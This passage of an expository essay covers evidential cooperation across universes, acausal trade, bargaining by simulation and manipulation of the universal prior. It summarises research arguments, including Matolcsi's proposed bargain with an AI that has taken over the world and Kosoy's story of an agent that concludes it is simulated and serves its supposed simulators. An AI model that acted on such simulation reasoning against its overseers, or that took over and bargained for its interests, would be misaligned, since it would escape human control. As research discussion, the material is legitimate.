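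Compromise is easiest when values add up across universes, as they do for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible. Each civilization can then do its part without knowing what the others are doing. But someone who wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof, so the civilizations have to divide the work without communicating. Oesterheld compares this to a lottery in which 20 people can send in their names, and the senders win a billion dollars each only if there are exactly five of them. If all 20 reason alike, their best strategy is for each to send their name with a probability of one in four, which gives about a 20% chance that anyone wins.

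### Bargaining without a meeting

Johannes Treutlein turns these ideas into a game in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Each of *n* civilizations has a type, which represents its values and its opportunities. It knows its own type but not the others', so it bargains with incomplete information. It does have beliefs about them, and its own type is evidence, since a civilization that finds itself with certain values has some reason to think those values are common. If every type *t* follows a strategy $\alpha_t$, the expected payoff to a civilization of type *t* is

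$$EU_t(\alpha)=u_{t,t}(\alpha_t)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})$$

Here $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability that a civilization of type *t* assigns to any given other civilization being of type *t′*, and $u_{t',t}$ is the benefit that a civilization of type *t′* produces for the values of type *t*. In a large world the second term is much larger than the first, so what a civilization does for itself in its own universe hardly affects the total. In the shared-project example, if all civilizations switch to cooperation, each type loses 3 for every civilization that shares its values and gains 7 for every one that does not. Both groups therefore gain only if each believes that at least 30% of the other civilizations belong to the other group.

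The parties never bargain, so each has to guess which compromise the others will choose. People who cannot communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as one, because it follows from a few plausible principles. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each would get without a bargain. Suppose two civilizations can divide 10 units between them however they like, and would otherwise get 4 and 2. The product of their gains is greatest when each gains 2, so they get 6 and 4.

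The disagreement point can matter as much as the rule. If the first civilization threatened to damage the second, and this lowered their fallback payoffs to 3 and 0, the solution would become 6.5 and 3.5. The threat would help the first civilization even though carrying it out would lower its own payoff. Treutlein doubts that coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody issues threats, but does not rule it out, because nobody makes offers either. He treats the choice of disagreement point as an open problem.

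### Equilibrium when choices are evidence

Ordinary game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing their choice while the others' choices stay the same. When two civilizations choose between selfish and shared projects, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose selfish ones. Treutlein adapts an alternative from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, the dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over all players' choices, in which every choice a player might make under it has the highest expected payoff, given what that choice indicates about the others' choices.

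For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that both civilizations choose the shared project, an 8% chance that both are selfish, and a 1% chance of each of the two mixed outcomes. If a civilization cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 90/91, and its expected payoff is about 13.9. If it is selfish, the other cooperates with probability 1/9, and its expected payoff is about 10.8. Since the selfish choice is worse, an equilibrium must give it no probability. We can shrink the probabilities of the three outcomes that involve selfishness towards zero while keeping their ratios fixed. In the limit, both civilizations certainly cooperate and get 14, while the expected payoff of a selfish choice is still about 10.8.

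In game theory, a "folk theorem" shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Treutlein proves one for this setting, showing that any outcome that makes some parties better off than a Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium. Evidential reasoners could consistently cooperate, but they might not, because mutual selfishness is a dependency equilibrium too. The 1/9 in the example above was an assumption, and if the other civilization were as likely to cooperate with a selfish partner as with a cooperative one, being selfish would be the better choice.

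### Weaker beliefs and smaller gains

Gains from compromise fall quickly if each type thinks the other is rare. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources and can spend them on either type's values. Returns follow a square root, so quadrupling the spending doubles the benefit. The table shows the Nash bargaining solution for a large world in which both types hold equally strong beliefs about each other.

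| Belief that another civilization has the other type | Share of resources spent on the other type's values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain is smaller because each type expects fewer partners and each partner spends less on that type's values. With logarithmic returns, where extra spending on one's own values loses its worth faster, the gains are larger and shrink more slowly. The case for ECL is therefore strongest for civilizations that can do little more for their own values at home.

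### Coalitions that leave

A group of civilizations may do better by cooperating only with one another. Suppose three civilizations can create a total gain of 15 by compromising and would share it equally, 5 each. If two of them could create a gain of 12 without the third, they would prefer to leave and take 6 each. The compromise can prevent this by giving those two 6 each and the third 3. But if any two could gain 12 on their own, every pair would need at least 12, which would require a total of 18. Since only 15 is available, some pair always has a reason to leave.

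Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can be unstable in this way. Whether any stable compromise exists depends on what the remaining civilizations do after others leave. If they choose whichever of their efficient strategies is worst for those who left, a stable compromise always exists as long as values add up across universes. If they go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise. One reason is that two civilizations can agree to produce something that a third hates, which leaves the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein proposes a different disagreement point that guarantees stability.

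Evidential reasoning may discourage some of these departures. If two civilizations exclude a third to improve their share, their choice is evidence that similar civilizations elsewhere are excluding them. This gives them a reason to include the third only if they see the two decisions as the same kind of choice, and the model does not specify when agents in different situations would do so.

### Objections from decision theory

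Causal decision theorists reject this argument because a civilization's choice causes nothing in other universes. Many philosophers agree with them about Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a smaller, visible prize. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both and 20% would take only the closed box. Experiments can't settle the dispute, because if you cooperate with an exact copy and it cooperates too, a causal decision theorist will say it would have done so anyway.

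One partial reply is that a causal theorist who expects to be copied tomorrow has a causal reason to commit today to cooperating with the copies. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near copies of everyone, so such a commitment would cover very many agents. It would not cover civilizations with an independent origin, which are the ones that matter for other computable universes. Another partial reply is that someone unsure which decision theory is right should give evidential reasoning some weight, since the stakes could be enormous according to that reasoning in a very large world. This assumes that one can measure the stakes of both theories on the same scale, which is disputed.

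Critics also argue that choosing by evidence leads to foolish behaviour. Suppose people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50 much more often than those who don't, but only because a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among those without it. A naive evidential reasoner would still avoid gum, because chewing is evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld replies that ECL relies on similar reasoning rather than on a shared cause like the gene, and that several theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with one's copies. Evidential reasoners may chew it too, because someone who has read the study and thought it through learns little about their genes from the decision they reach.

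Knowledge about the other parties can also remove the reason to cooperate, as it did when Alice had already seen what her copy gave her. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who tells each of the twenty players in Hofstadter's game that 18 of the other 19 will almost certainly keep the money. Each player then keeps it too, and the prediction comes true. A civilization that simulated others in enough detail to manipulate their inductors might also learn what those others will do, and would then lose its reason for ECL unless it was updateless.

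### Weak correlations and unknown values

Hofstadter ran his game with friends and colleagues, and 14 of the 20 kept the money. Those who gave mostly had reasons other than correlation, such as not wanting to appear in print as someone who hadn't. In a later prisoner's dilemma experiment, however, players betrayed the other player 97% of the time when they knew the other had betrayed them, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Evidential reasoning would produce this pattern, but the usual explanation is that people are irrational. Oesterheld concludes that people who take ECL seriously probably correlate only weakly with the average person, and he relies on the number of distant agents to make up for it.

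Some correlations might be negative, so that if we help others, they are less likely to help. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, because few agents would reason as we do and then do the opposite. Also, if *n* agents each either cooperate or don't, the average covariance between two of them, a measure of how much their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than $-1/(4(n-1))$, which is about minus one in four million for a million agents. This limits only the average, so a particular agent could still be an exception.

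Cooperation also requires someone to discover what distant agents value and act on it, which is hard. Oesterheld replies that we do not know how common our own values are either. Since people on Earth want many different things, it would be odd to assume that only our own values are widespread elsewhere. He looks to biological and cultural evolution for clues about which values are common, and suggests preventing outcomes that almost everyone dislikes, such as war and premature death. Better-informed descendants could do the more precise work. Uncertainty still reduces the gains, because civilizations that cannot identify one another's values will waste some of the resources they devote to cooperation.

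If every possible universe exists, as some views behind the universal prior suggest, then everything happens somewhere whatever anyone does, and it is unclear how helping could improve the total. Oesterheld does not solve this problem of infinite value, but he expects that a solution would preserve most conclusions from the finite case. A civilization could instead weight universes by simplicity, as the universal prior weights programs, which can keep the totals finite. It would then care less about agents in universes that take longer to describe, and cooperators who used different weights would have to account for that disagreement in their compromise.

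## Acausal trade and bargaining by simulation

In acausal trade, a civilization predicts what particular distant strangers will do and helps only those whose policy is to help in return, whereas a civilization that practises ECL helps strangers without predicting what each will do. The parties to a trade need not have similar minds or a common theory of choice, as long as each can predict the other well enough.

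### An exchange without messages

Suppose civilization A wants music and civilization B wants gardens. A can make three gardens for each unit of music it gives up, and B can make three units of music for each garden it gives up. If each gives up ten units of its own good to make the other's, the two universes together gain 20 units of music and 20 gardens.

A cannot send B an offer or inspect B's universe afterwards, so it works out B's policy from a simulation, or from a theory of which universes exist and how life develops in them. B does the same with A. If A finds that B would make music whatever A did, or would never make it, A has no reason to make gardens. A has a reason to make gardens only if B makes music when, and only when, it predicts that A makes gardens. Likewise, B has a reason to make music only if A's policy has the same form.

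A therefore needs to know that B exists, what B values, what B can produce and how B's decision depends on its prediction of A. B needs to know the same about A. Each must also care about what happens in the other's universe, because that is where the other carries out its side of the trade.

The predictions can be imperfect. Let *c* be the cost to A of helping and *b* the value to A of B's help. Let *e* be the probability that B exists and has the right kind of policy, and *r* the probability that such a B predicts A's choice correctly. If A helps, B helps with probability *r*. If A doesn't, B helps by mistake with probability 1 − *r*. Helping is worthwhile for A if

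$$e\,(2r-1)\,b > c$$

In the example, *c* is 10 and *b* is 30. If A is certain that B exists, it should help when B's predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 95% of the time, A should help if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that B exists and is willing to trade.

If A is a causal decision theorist, it will reject this calculation because its choice has no effect on what B predicts. A keeps its ten units, B foresees this, and no trade happens. An evidential A can also fail to trade if its study of B gives a definite answer before it decides, because its decision is then no longer evidence about B. That puts A in the same position as Alice after she had seen her copy's $3. An updateless A follows the policy it would have chosen before studying B. Neither party ever sees the goods, so the temptation to cheat arises when one of them finishes calculating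 what the other will do, rather than on delivery as in ordinary trade.

### Finding partners and settling terms

There may be far more possible sets of values than atoms in a universe. A civilization that divided its universe equally among them would then have less than one atom for each, so it needs some way to tell which partners are likely to exist.

A trader can ignore anyone who would not understand the trade or could not predict it. It can also simulate the early histories of many civilizations to see which values become common, and stop a simulation early if the civilization's values settle before it grows very large. Some partners may also be easy to satisfy. A civilization that wants atomically perfect crystals may accept a great many imperfect ones instead, and civilizations with slightly different ideas of perfection may accept the same imperfect crystals.

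The search for trading partners is easiest between universes that share a history. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, branches that separated recently share almost all of their past, so each can guess fairly well what the others contain. Civilizations under different laws of physics have no shared past to base such guesses on.

Natural selection gives little reason to expect trading partners, since the benefit of a trade arrives in a universe where the trader has no descendants. A civilization that controls its own development might still trade because it finds the argument for doing so convincing. How many do so is a guess, and *e* depends directly on it.

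The parties must also arrive at the same terms. If A gives up ten units, both are better off as long as B gives up between 3⅓ and 30 gardens. But if A insists on at least 20 and B will give at most 10, they don't trade. They cannot haggle, so each has to guess which terms the other finds obvious. Equal sacrifices are a natural choice here. The Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein proposed as a focal point for ECL, could work in less symmetrical cases. Doubt about the partner also changes the terms. If A thinks there is only a 30% chance that B exists and trades, it needs B to give up more than 11 gardens to make up for the ten units it gives up, even if B's predictions are perfect.

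### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Suppose A simulates B to find out whether B will make music. B's decision depends on whether A makes gardens, so the simulated B simulates A. The A in that simulation simulates B again, and the calculation never reaches an answer.

Some policies avoid this regress. For example, each party could help unconditionally 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other and do whatever it does. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, when one party helps unconditionally, and every level above copies that decision. Two parties with this policy always help each other, though 5% of the time each would also help a partner that never gives anything. Each party needs an exact copy of the other's program and enough computing power to run the nested simulations.

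A more general solution is to find predictions that are already consistent with one another. The main obstacle is what game theorists call the grain-of-truth problem. An agent that updates its beliefs on evidence will come to predict accurately if it initially gave the truth some positive probability. But suppose two agents each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. The first agent's best response may be missing from the second's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The universal prior has the same problem. It covers every program, but an ideal agent that plans with the prior is uncomputable, so no program in the prior contains one.

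Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, prove that the gap can be closed. They allow programs to consult an oracle, which answers questions such as "Given these data, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than 70%?" This probability is the weighted prediction of all programs that can consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers depend on the programs, and the programs' output depends on the answers. They prove that for every suitable weighting of the programs, at least one oracle gives consistent answers.

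The oracle avoids paradoxes because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the figure in the question. In an example from earlier work on a similar oracle, a program asks whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one-half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Always giving the same answer would be wrong, whether it was "yes" or "no". If the oracle tosses a fair coin instead, the program prints a 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

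An agent with this predictor can live among others who use it, and its predictions still converge on the truth. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents who plan with it, looking further and further ahead, end up close to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. The agents treat their own choices as evidence, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves. The universal prior favors such reasoning because a program for a universe with two similar agents has to describe their common features only once. Under the prior, then, an agent's strategy is never wholly independent of its surroundings, whichever computer defines the prior.

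So mutual prediction is logically possible, but these theorems do not show that separate civilizations could achieve it. No computer can implement the oracle. The agents learn about one another through a long history of interaction, which civilizations in separate universes do not have. Nobody knows whether a given prior has only one consistent predictor, so two civilizations that each worked one out might get different predictors.

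The equilibrium concept is also weak, because any set of deterministic strategies can be a subjective equilibrium given suitable beliefs. An agent that expects disaster if it changes its behaviour will never change it, and so will never discover its mistake. Likewise, a civilization that refuses to trade because it expects nothing in return could be in equilibrium. It would be even less likely to discover a mistake, since it couldn't see anything others did in return.

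### Rewarding simulated copies

One party can avoid much of the difficulty by simulating the other in its situation many times and rewarding the copies that do what the first party wants. The original, in its own universe, has the same experiences as the copies up to the moment of decision, so it cannot tell whether it is one of them. If it is a copy, it will be rewarded for complying.

Such an offer can influence even a causal decision theorist, because a copy's compliance causes the simulator to reward it. But a causal decision theorist would have no reason to run the simulations to influence the original in another universe, because running copies has no effect on the original.

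Mutual prediction becomes simpler too. The simulator watches what the copies do, so it does not have to predict it. The original needs only a rough idea of how many simulations there are and what the people running them want. It has to work out their wishes for itself, because if a simulator sent the copies a message, the original would notice that it had received none and conclude that it was the original.

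Suppose a simulator runs 999 copies of a decision-maker for every original. Complying uses up 100 units of the original's resources. Each copy that complies sees a reward of 1 unit, such as a vault of gold, but simulating the vault takes only 0.001 units of the simulator's real resources. The decision-maker believes it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

| What the decision-maker counts | Gain to the 999 copies | Loss to the original | Total if all comply |
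|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards that it would observe | 999 | 100 | +899 |
| Real resources | 0.999 | 100 | −99.001 |

A decision-maker that counts observed rewards complies because it expects to gain about 0.9 units on average, but one that counts real resources declines because it would get only about 1 unit in exchange for 100.

A decision-maker that counts observed rewards is easy to exploit. The simulator needs only 101 copies to make compliance look worthwhile, and their rewards use about 0.1 units of its resources in total, while the original gives up 100. The simulator can strengthen the illusion with few extra resources by making more copies or showing them larger vaults. If the decision-maker counts resources instead, the simulator has to offer more than 100 units of real resources in total, however many copies it runs. It will do this only if it values what the original gives up more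 than the resources it offers, as in any trade that benefits both sides.

### A deal or a trick

David Matolcsi distinguishes between these cases in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), a post about an oracle that gives terrible advice because simulations that take few resources to run have distorted its probabilities. He argues that we should act on expected values, which weight each possibility by how much our decision matters there, rather than on the probability of what we will see next. In the comments, he says that being recreated in a tiny simulation should not change what you do, but that being recreated in a large one, or being promised something outside it, is "a fair deal" and should change it.

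The offer of vaults is a trick by this standard. It would be a deal if the simulator set aside 200 real units for the copies to use as they wished. Matolcsi applies the same standard to himself. He believes he is probably in a short-lived simulation, because simulators may take a special interest in people who think about simulations. But he would refuse a 100-dollar bet that the simulators were about to reveal themselves, because the winnings would be worth very little in a world about to end.

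The line is harder to draw for someone who cares mainly about their own experiences. If each copy gets a pleasant afternoon, the pleasure may be real even though the simulator used almost no resources to provide it. Someone who regards the copies as versions of themselves could reasonably count all 999 afternoons. Matolcsi says he has no really good answers for selfish people and doubts that caring about "this me" and not the other copies is coherent.

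The decision-maker also has to compare resources in different universes. Suppose it weights universes by simplicity, and the simulator's universe has a description 10 bits shorter than its own. A unit there counts 1,024 times as much, so 0.999 units there are worth about 1,023 units in its own universe, and an original that would lose 100 should accept. If the weights are wrong, counting resources doesn't protect the original from a bad trade. No observation before the decision can correct the mistake, because the copies see the same things as the original.

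One commenter on the post thinks we choose such weights much as we choose our values, although some choices are more natural than others. On this view the weights cannot be mistaken in the ordinary sense, and civilizations with different weights have more to trade. Matolcsi finds it plausible that there is an objective measure of how real each universe is. If there is one, a decision-maker that consistently gives the simulators' universe too much weight will keep accepting bad offers.

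### A bargain for humanity's survival

Matolcsi's companion post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), proposes a bargain between an AI that has taken over the world and doesn't care about humans and a human civilization elsewhere that built its AI safely and now controls a large part of its universe. The civilization simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI and watches what each AI does if it takes over. If the AI leaves people alive and free on Earth and modifies itself so that it can never harm them, the civilization gives it ten real planets. Otherwise, the AI can expect at best a server to run on.

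The AI must make this commitment before it is clever enough to detect the simulation, and without first testing whether its world is real. A real AI that accepted these terms would spare the Earth and then expand through the universe. It would gradually become convinced that it was not in a simulation, but by then it could not break its commitment.

An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible values ten planets ten times as much as one. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so sparing the Earth is worthwhile if the chance of being in such a simulation is greater than 1 in 11. The ten planets are real, unlike the gold in the vaults. The humans can offer more than they ask for because their values have diminishing returns. They care a great deal whether people on another Earth survive, and much less about having ten extra planets.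 Someone who wants only the greatest total happiness would see the exchange as a loss, since ten planets could hold more happy people than one.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose objections Matolcsi answers, had argued that nobody can get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi accepts this, so he asks for only a small share. Humans also can't compensate the AI with resources it gave them, because they could never return more than they had received. The resources have to come from worlds where humans succeeded without any bargain.

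The number of planets a successful civilization must give up for each planet spared therefore depends on how common successful worlds are. If humans succeed in one world out of a thousand, each successful civilization has to give up about 1,000 planets for every planet spared in a failed world, for instance by running 100 simulations and giving ten planets to each AI. Soares suggested that we might be 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. That would raise the number to about 4 × 10²², and by his estimate the successful civilizations would struggle to save a single star with all their matter. Matolcsi thinks the odds are nowhere near that bad. He also argues that the successful civilization could have branched off from ours 200 years ago, as long as it is similar enough for our plans to be evidence of what it does.

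Soares also objected that the successful humans would not know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Simulation avoids this problem, since the humans can look at the AI they have simulated and give it planets to use as it likes. If an AI wanted to use its planets in ways the humans could not permit, Matolcsi would offer it a substitute that it valued as much, but accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs.

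The AI could also lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. If doing so delayed its expansion, some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. To allow for competition from expanding aliens, Matolcsi raises this to at most one part in a hundred million, and he would increase the AI's compensation to cover the loss.

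A more serious problem is that the AI may think of many possible simulators, each wanting something different, and not know whom to please. Matolcsi considers this unlikely, because an AI that asked who would simulate the Earth at this moment in its history would think first of the Earth's own descendants. This argument is fairly convincing for an AI that knows it was built by humans on the verge of such a transition. It would not help a civilization trying to influence strangers, because they might have no obvious first guess about who was simulating them.

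One part of the proposal seems to conflict with Matolcsi's distinction between deals and tricks. An AI might conclude that humans had almost no chance of success, so he suggests interfering with the simulated AIs' thinking to make them reach the same conclusion wrongly. A real AI could then no longer trust its own estimate. If humans do have a fair chance, this only keeps the AI from mistakenly rejecting a good deal. But if they have almost none, it persuades the AI to give up a planet for payments too rare to compensate it.

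### Threats

A simulator can also punish copies that refuse. Threats take fewer resources than rewards, because a simulator has to provide a reward whenever its offer works but has to carry out a threat only when the threat fails. Counting only real resources doesn't protect a decision-maker who cares about suffering, because a simulated person's pain may be real, and a civilization that cares about distant universes has reason to prevent pain wherever it occurs.

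Once a threat exists, both causal and evidential reasoning may favor giving in. A causal reasoner that may be a copy wants to avoid punishment. An evidential reasoner takes its refusal as evidence that the other copies also refuse and are punished. The case for refusing is that the simulator chose this decision-maker because it expected compliance, and it would have had nothing to gain from running the simulations if it had predicted a refusal.

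Suppose that a civilization loses 100 units of value if it gives in to a threat and 1,000 if it is punished for refusing. If simulators threaten 90% of the civilizations that would give in and 2% of those that would refuse, the average losses are 90 for giving in and 20 for refusing. Refusing is the better policy as long as simulators threaten fewer than 9% of those who would refuse. A civilization must choose its policy regardless of whether it has already been threatened, as updateless decision theory recommends. In Nash bargaining, this means calculating each side's fallback as if nobody had made a threat. A shared norm against coercion would help, but a civilization can benefit from adopting the policy alone.

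A policy of refusing to give in to threats depends on simulators that predict well and want something other than the punishment itself. A simulator that misjudges its target may make a threat that fails and then carry it out, and one that enjoys cruelty will not be discouraged. A simulator could also adopt a policy of threatening everyone whether or not they give in, hoping that others would predict this and submit. On Earth, the party that commits first often has the advantage, but events in separate universes have no common order in time, so neither side commits first.

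A civilization that refuses threats must be able to tell them from offers. One test is whether it ends up worse off, by its own values, than if the other party had never tried to influence it. Matolcsi says that his bargain passes, because most AIs would be glad to have extra simulated versions of themselves, and even an uncooperative one can retire to a server. He rejects punishment mainly on moral grounds, since it deliberately makes things worse by another agent's values. His proposal for AIs that care only about survival is harder to classify. A simulated AI that hands power to a successor loyal to humans is sure to survive. One that only spares humanity has a 50% chance, and one that needlessly harms people has at most 25%. Whether the 25% is a smaller gift or a punishment depends on whether the AI compares it with never having existed or with being left alone.

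Anyone can also invent a threat. A commenter on Matolcsi's post about the oracle argued that an agent influenced by the possibility of simulators would hand over all its money to the first stranger who claimed to be one. Another commenter answered that giving in would not be logical, since without any evidence it might bring as much punishment as reward. Matolcsi replied that the possible punishments and rewards do not always cancel out, because some acts would suit almost any simulator. He would like to make reasonable deals with simulators, which a civilization could not do if it ignored them altogether.

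## When manipulation pays better than trade

Whether a civilization gains more by manipulating a distant decision-maker or by trading with them depends on who the decision-maker is and who else wants to influence the decision. The table compares four strategies from the civilization's point of view.

| Strategy | What the other party must understand | What the civilization pays | Who loses | What makes it fail |
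|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior manipulation | Nothing about the plan, but its inductor must correctly estimate what the civilization does | Research into physics and targets, then control of a few output channels | The target, and rivals who wanted a different prediction | A shorter honest program, a wrong guess about the target's prior, a suspicious target, or rivals |
| ECL | Why correlated choices are a reason to cooperate | Resources for strangers' values | Nobody, if the parties use fair weights | Weak correlation, or ignorance of what others value |
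| Acausal trade | That the civilization exists, what it wants, and how its help depends on theirs | Research into the partner, and the goods | Nobody, if both predict correctly | No partner, wrong predictions, or no shared idea of the terms |
| Simulation-based bargaining | That it may be a copy, and roughly what the simulators want | Simulations, and any rewards or punishments | Nobody, if the rewards are real; the target, if they are illusory or the offer is a threat | A policy of refusal, or too many possible simulators |

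A target that acts blindly on its predictions can be manipulated but can't be traded with. Suppose an engineer in another universe asks her inductor whether a new kind of reactor is safe. It gives a probability of 99.9%, and she builds the reactor. If manipulators caused that prediction, they got the reactor without giving her anything. They could not have traded for it, because she doesn't suspect that anyone wants it built and so can't make her decision depend on what they would do in return.

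But her inductor has to be good enough to estimate what the manipulators do, so manipulation works best on a target that has a powerful inductor and doesn't ask how that inductor reached its answer.

Now suppose the engineer examines the programs behind the 99.9% and finds that most of their weight belongs to simulated civilizations with an interest in reactors. She can discount the figure or put off the decision. She has also learned much of what she would need to know to trade with them. If they would do something she values in return, she might agree to build them a reactor that she has checked by other means.

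She could also stop using the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that other civilizations may reason as we do, and if Xu is right, they could all come to distrust the prior. Nobody would then use it for important decisions, so nobody would have a reason to manipulate it. The exception would be a civilization with so much computing power that it started using a close approximation as soon as someone there discovered the rule, before anyone had thought about the danger.

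### Whether reasoning protects the target

Refusing to give in to threats can deter them, and the same policy might also protect a target against manipulation. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader reasoned that manipulators would have no motive to interfere with the predictions of a target that followed this policy. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. The manipulators' predictions are the target's own beliefs about the world, so any suspicion of them would have to come from those same beliefs.

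The first reader answered that an agent's model of the world includes a model of itself. Someone who would certainly take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem should think it very unlikely that the predictor has left it empty. Similarly, a target that knows it would not comply can think it unlikely that anyone has simulated it.

The two readers seem to have different attacks in mind. Simulators who promise gold or threaten punishment need the target to understand roughly what they want, and the target can resolve to refuse. A false forecast that a reactor is safe contains no demand, so a policy of refusal helps only if the target can tell which forecasts manipulators would want to falsify.

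Reasoning about manipulators can also make a target more vulnerable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, illustrates this in a review of Xu's post with a story about seven wizards who summon a highly intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being accepts only theories that explain its own observations, and it cannot explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a patch of sea. It studies the universes that simple laws produce and finds that many of their civilizations would simulate a world like its own from its point of view. It concludes that it is in such a simulation and sets out to do what the simulators want.

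Kosoy uses the story to argue that the danger does not depend on the details of Solomonoff's rule. The being is vulnerable because it prefers simple explanations, its theories are about its own observations, and it is clever enough to study other universes. She thinks a reliable defence probably requires an agent that no longer treats its observations as what every theory must explain.

A commenter doubted that people would behave like the being, since no argument about other universes would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. Kosoy replied that people already let surgeons cut them open for their own good, and that someone confident enough that stabbing led to heaven and not stabbing led to hell might see it the same way. The commenter suggested that an artificial agent could stop and ask for guidance whenever a plan seemed good in some ways and terrible in others. Kosoy answered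 that an agent that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, but that if the agent tolerated some conflict, the simulation hypothesis would win, because that hypothesis explains so much that the true one leaves unexplained.

The being in the story never asks what it would get for obeying or what would happen if it refused. A target can discover its manipulators and still make a bad deal with them. One commenter on Wyeth's post described manipulation itself as a bad acausal trade, in which the target gives up its universe for a small share of another universe that its prior weights too heavily.

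Wyeth objected that a causal decision theorist acts only for the universe it believes it is in, and that experience would correct a mistaken belief. The commenter replied that the correction might come too late, because the simulators could ask for something irreversible before their promised reward was due. Wyeth had noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. A target that always complies learns whether a promised reward arrives but not whether a threatened punishment would have been carried out.

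### Taking and buying

Suppose a civilization does not know whether its target reasons about who might be manipulating it. Full control of the target's decision is worth 100 units to the civilization. Manipulation uses up 1 unit and works only if the target does not reason about its manipulators. A target that does would instead accept a deal in which the civilization gives up 10 units and gets 30.

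| Strategy | Blind target | Reasoning target |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | +99 | −1 |
| Trade | −10 | +20 |

If the civilization knows whether its target reasons, it can trade with a target that does and manipulate one that doesn't. If it doesn't know, and the target reasons with probability *u*, manipulation is worth $100(1-u)-1$ and trade is worth $30u-10$, so manipulation is better unless *u* is above about 84%. Successful trade gains less than successful manipulation because trade must leave both sides better off, while a manipulator can take everything.

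If a civilization cares about the target's losses and counts the harm as 90 units, successful manipulation is worth only 10 units to it, and trade is better once *u* is above 47.5%. A civilization that practises ECL would have to count such losses if the target's values were among those it had agreed to serve. ECL is less sensitive to the type of target because it depends on how many civilizations reason alike, not on whether any one of them can detect a false prediction.

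Competition reduces the gains from both trade and manipulation. If several civilizations trade for the same decision, each has a reason to offer more, and the target receives the extra. If they try to manipulate the target instead, each has a reason to put more effort into its own version of the prediction. The target gets nothing from this effort, and much of it only offsets the efforts of the others.

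### A contest for influence

Economists study rivalry of this kind with a model called a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's share of a prize depends on how much it spends. As an illustration, suppose that *n* equally capable manipulators compete for influence worth *V* to each of them, and that each gets a share of the influence equal to its share of the total spending. If the others together spend *X*, a manipulator that spends *x* gains

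$$V\,\frac{x}{x+X}-x$$

Its best choice satisfies $VX/(x+X)^2=1$. Since all the manipulators are alike, each makes the same choice, so $X=(n-1)x$ and

$$x=\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

Each gets influence worth $V/n$ and, after subtracting the resources it used, keeps $V/n^2$. If they could agree, without using any resources, to divide the influence equally and not compete for it, each would keep $V/n$.

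| Manipulators | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps | Each would keep under a costless bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* |
| 10 | 0.09*V* | 0.9*V* | 0.01*V* | 0.1*V* |
| 100 | 0.0099*V* | 0.99*V* | 0.0001*V* | 0.01*V* |

With 100 manipulators, the contest uses up 99% of what the influence is worth. A bargain would make each of them slightly less than 100 times better off, because they would still have to spend something to outweigh the honest programs.

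The result depends on how strongly spending affects the shares. In the general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), each contestant's share is proportional to its spending raised to the power τ. The example uses τ = 1. With 100 contestants and τ = 0.5, each would keep about 0.005*V*, or half the value of its share. With τ at 100/99 or more, each would keep nothing on average.

There is some reason to use τ = 1 for the universal prior, because a manipulator that halves its probability of attempting the plan halves both its expected spending and its weight. Its influence is therefore proportional to its expected spending, but only until the probability reaches one. If a full attempt uses only 0.001*V* of resources, all 100 manipulators make the attempt, and each keeps 0.009*V*. A bargain would then save them little, unless they had other ways to gain weight by spending more, such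 as controlling more output channels.

The waste from rivalry also depends on the cost of effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest in which a fixed fraction of the contestants win a prize and each contestant's cost rises with the square of their effort. Doubling the prize doubles the ratio of total costs to total winnings, so total costs exceed total winnings once the prize is large enough. Nobody knows what the corresponding costs are for civilizations that control output channels, so the factor of 100 is only an example of how large the waste might be.

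### Whether rivals would give up

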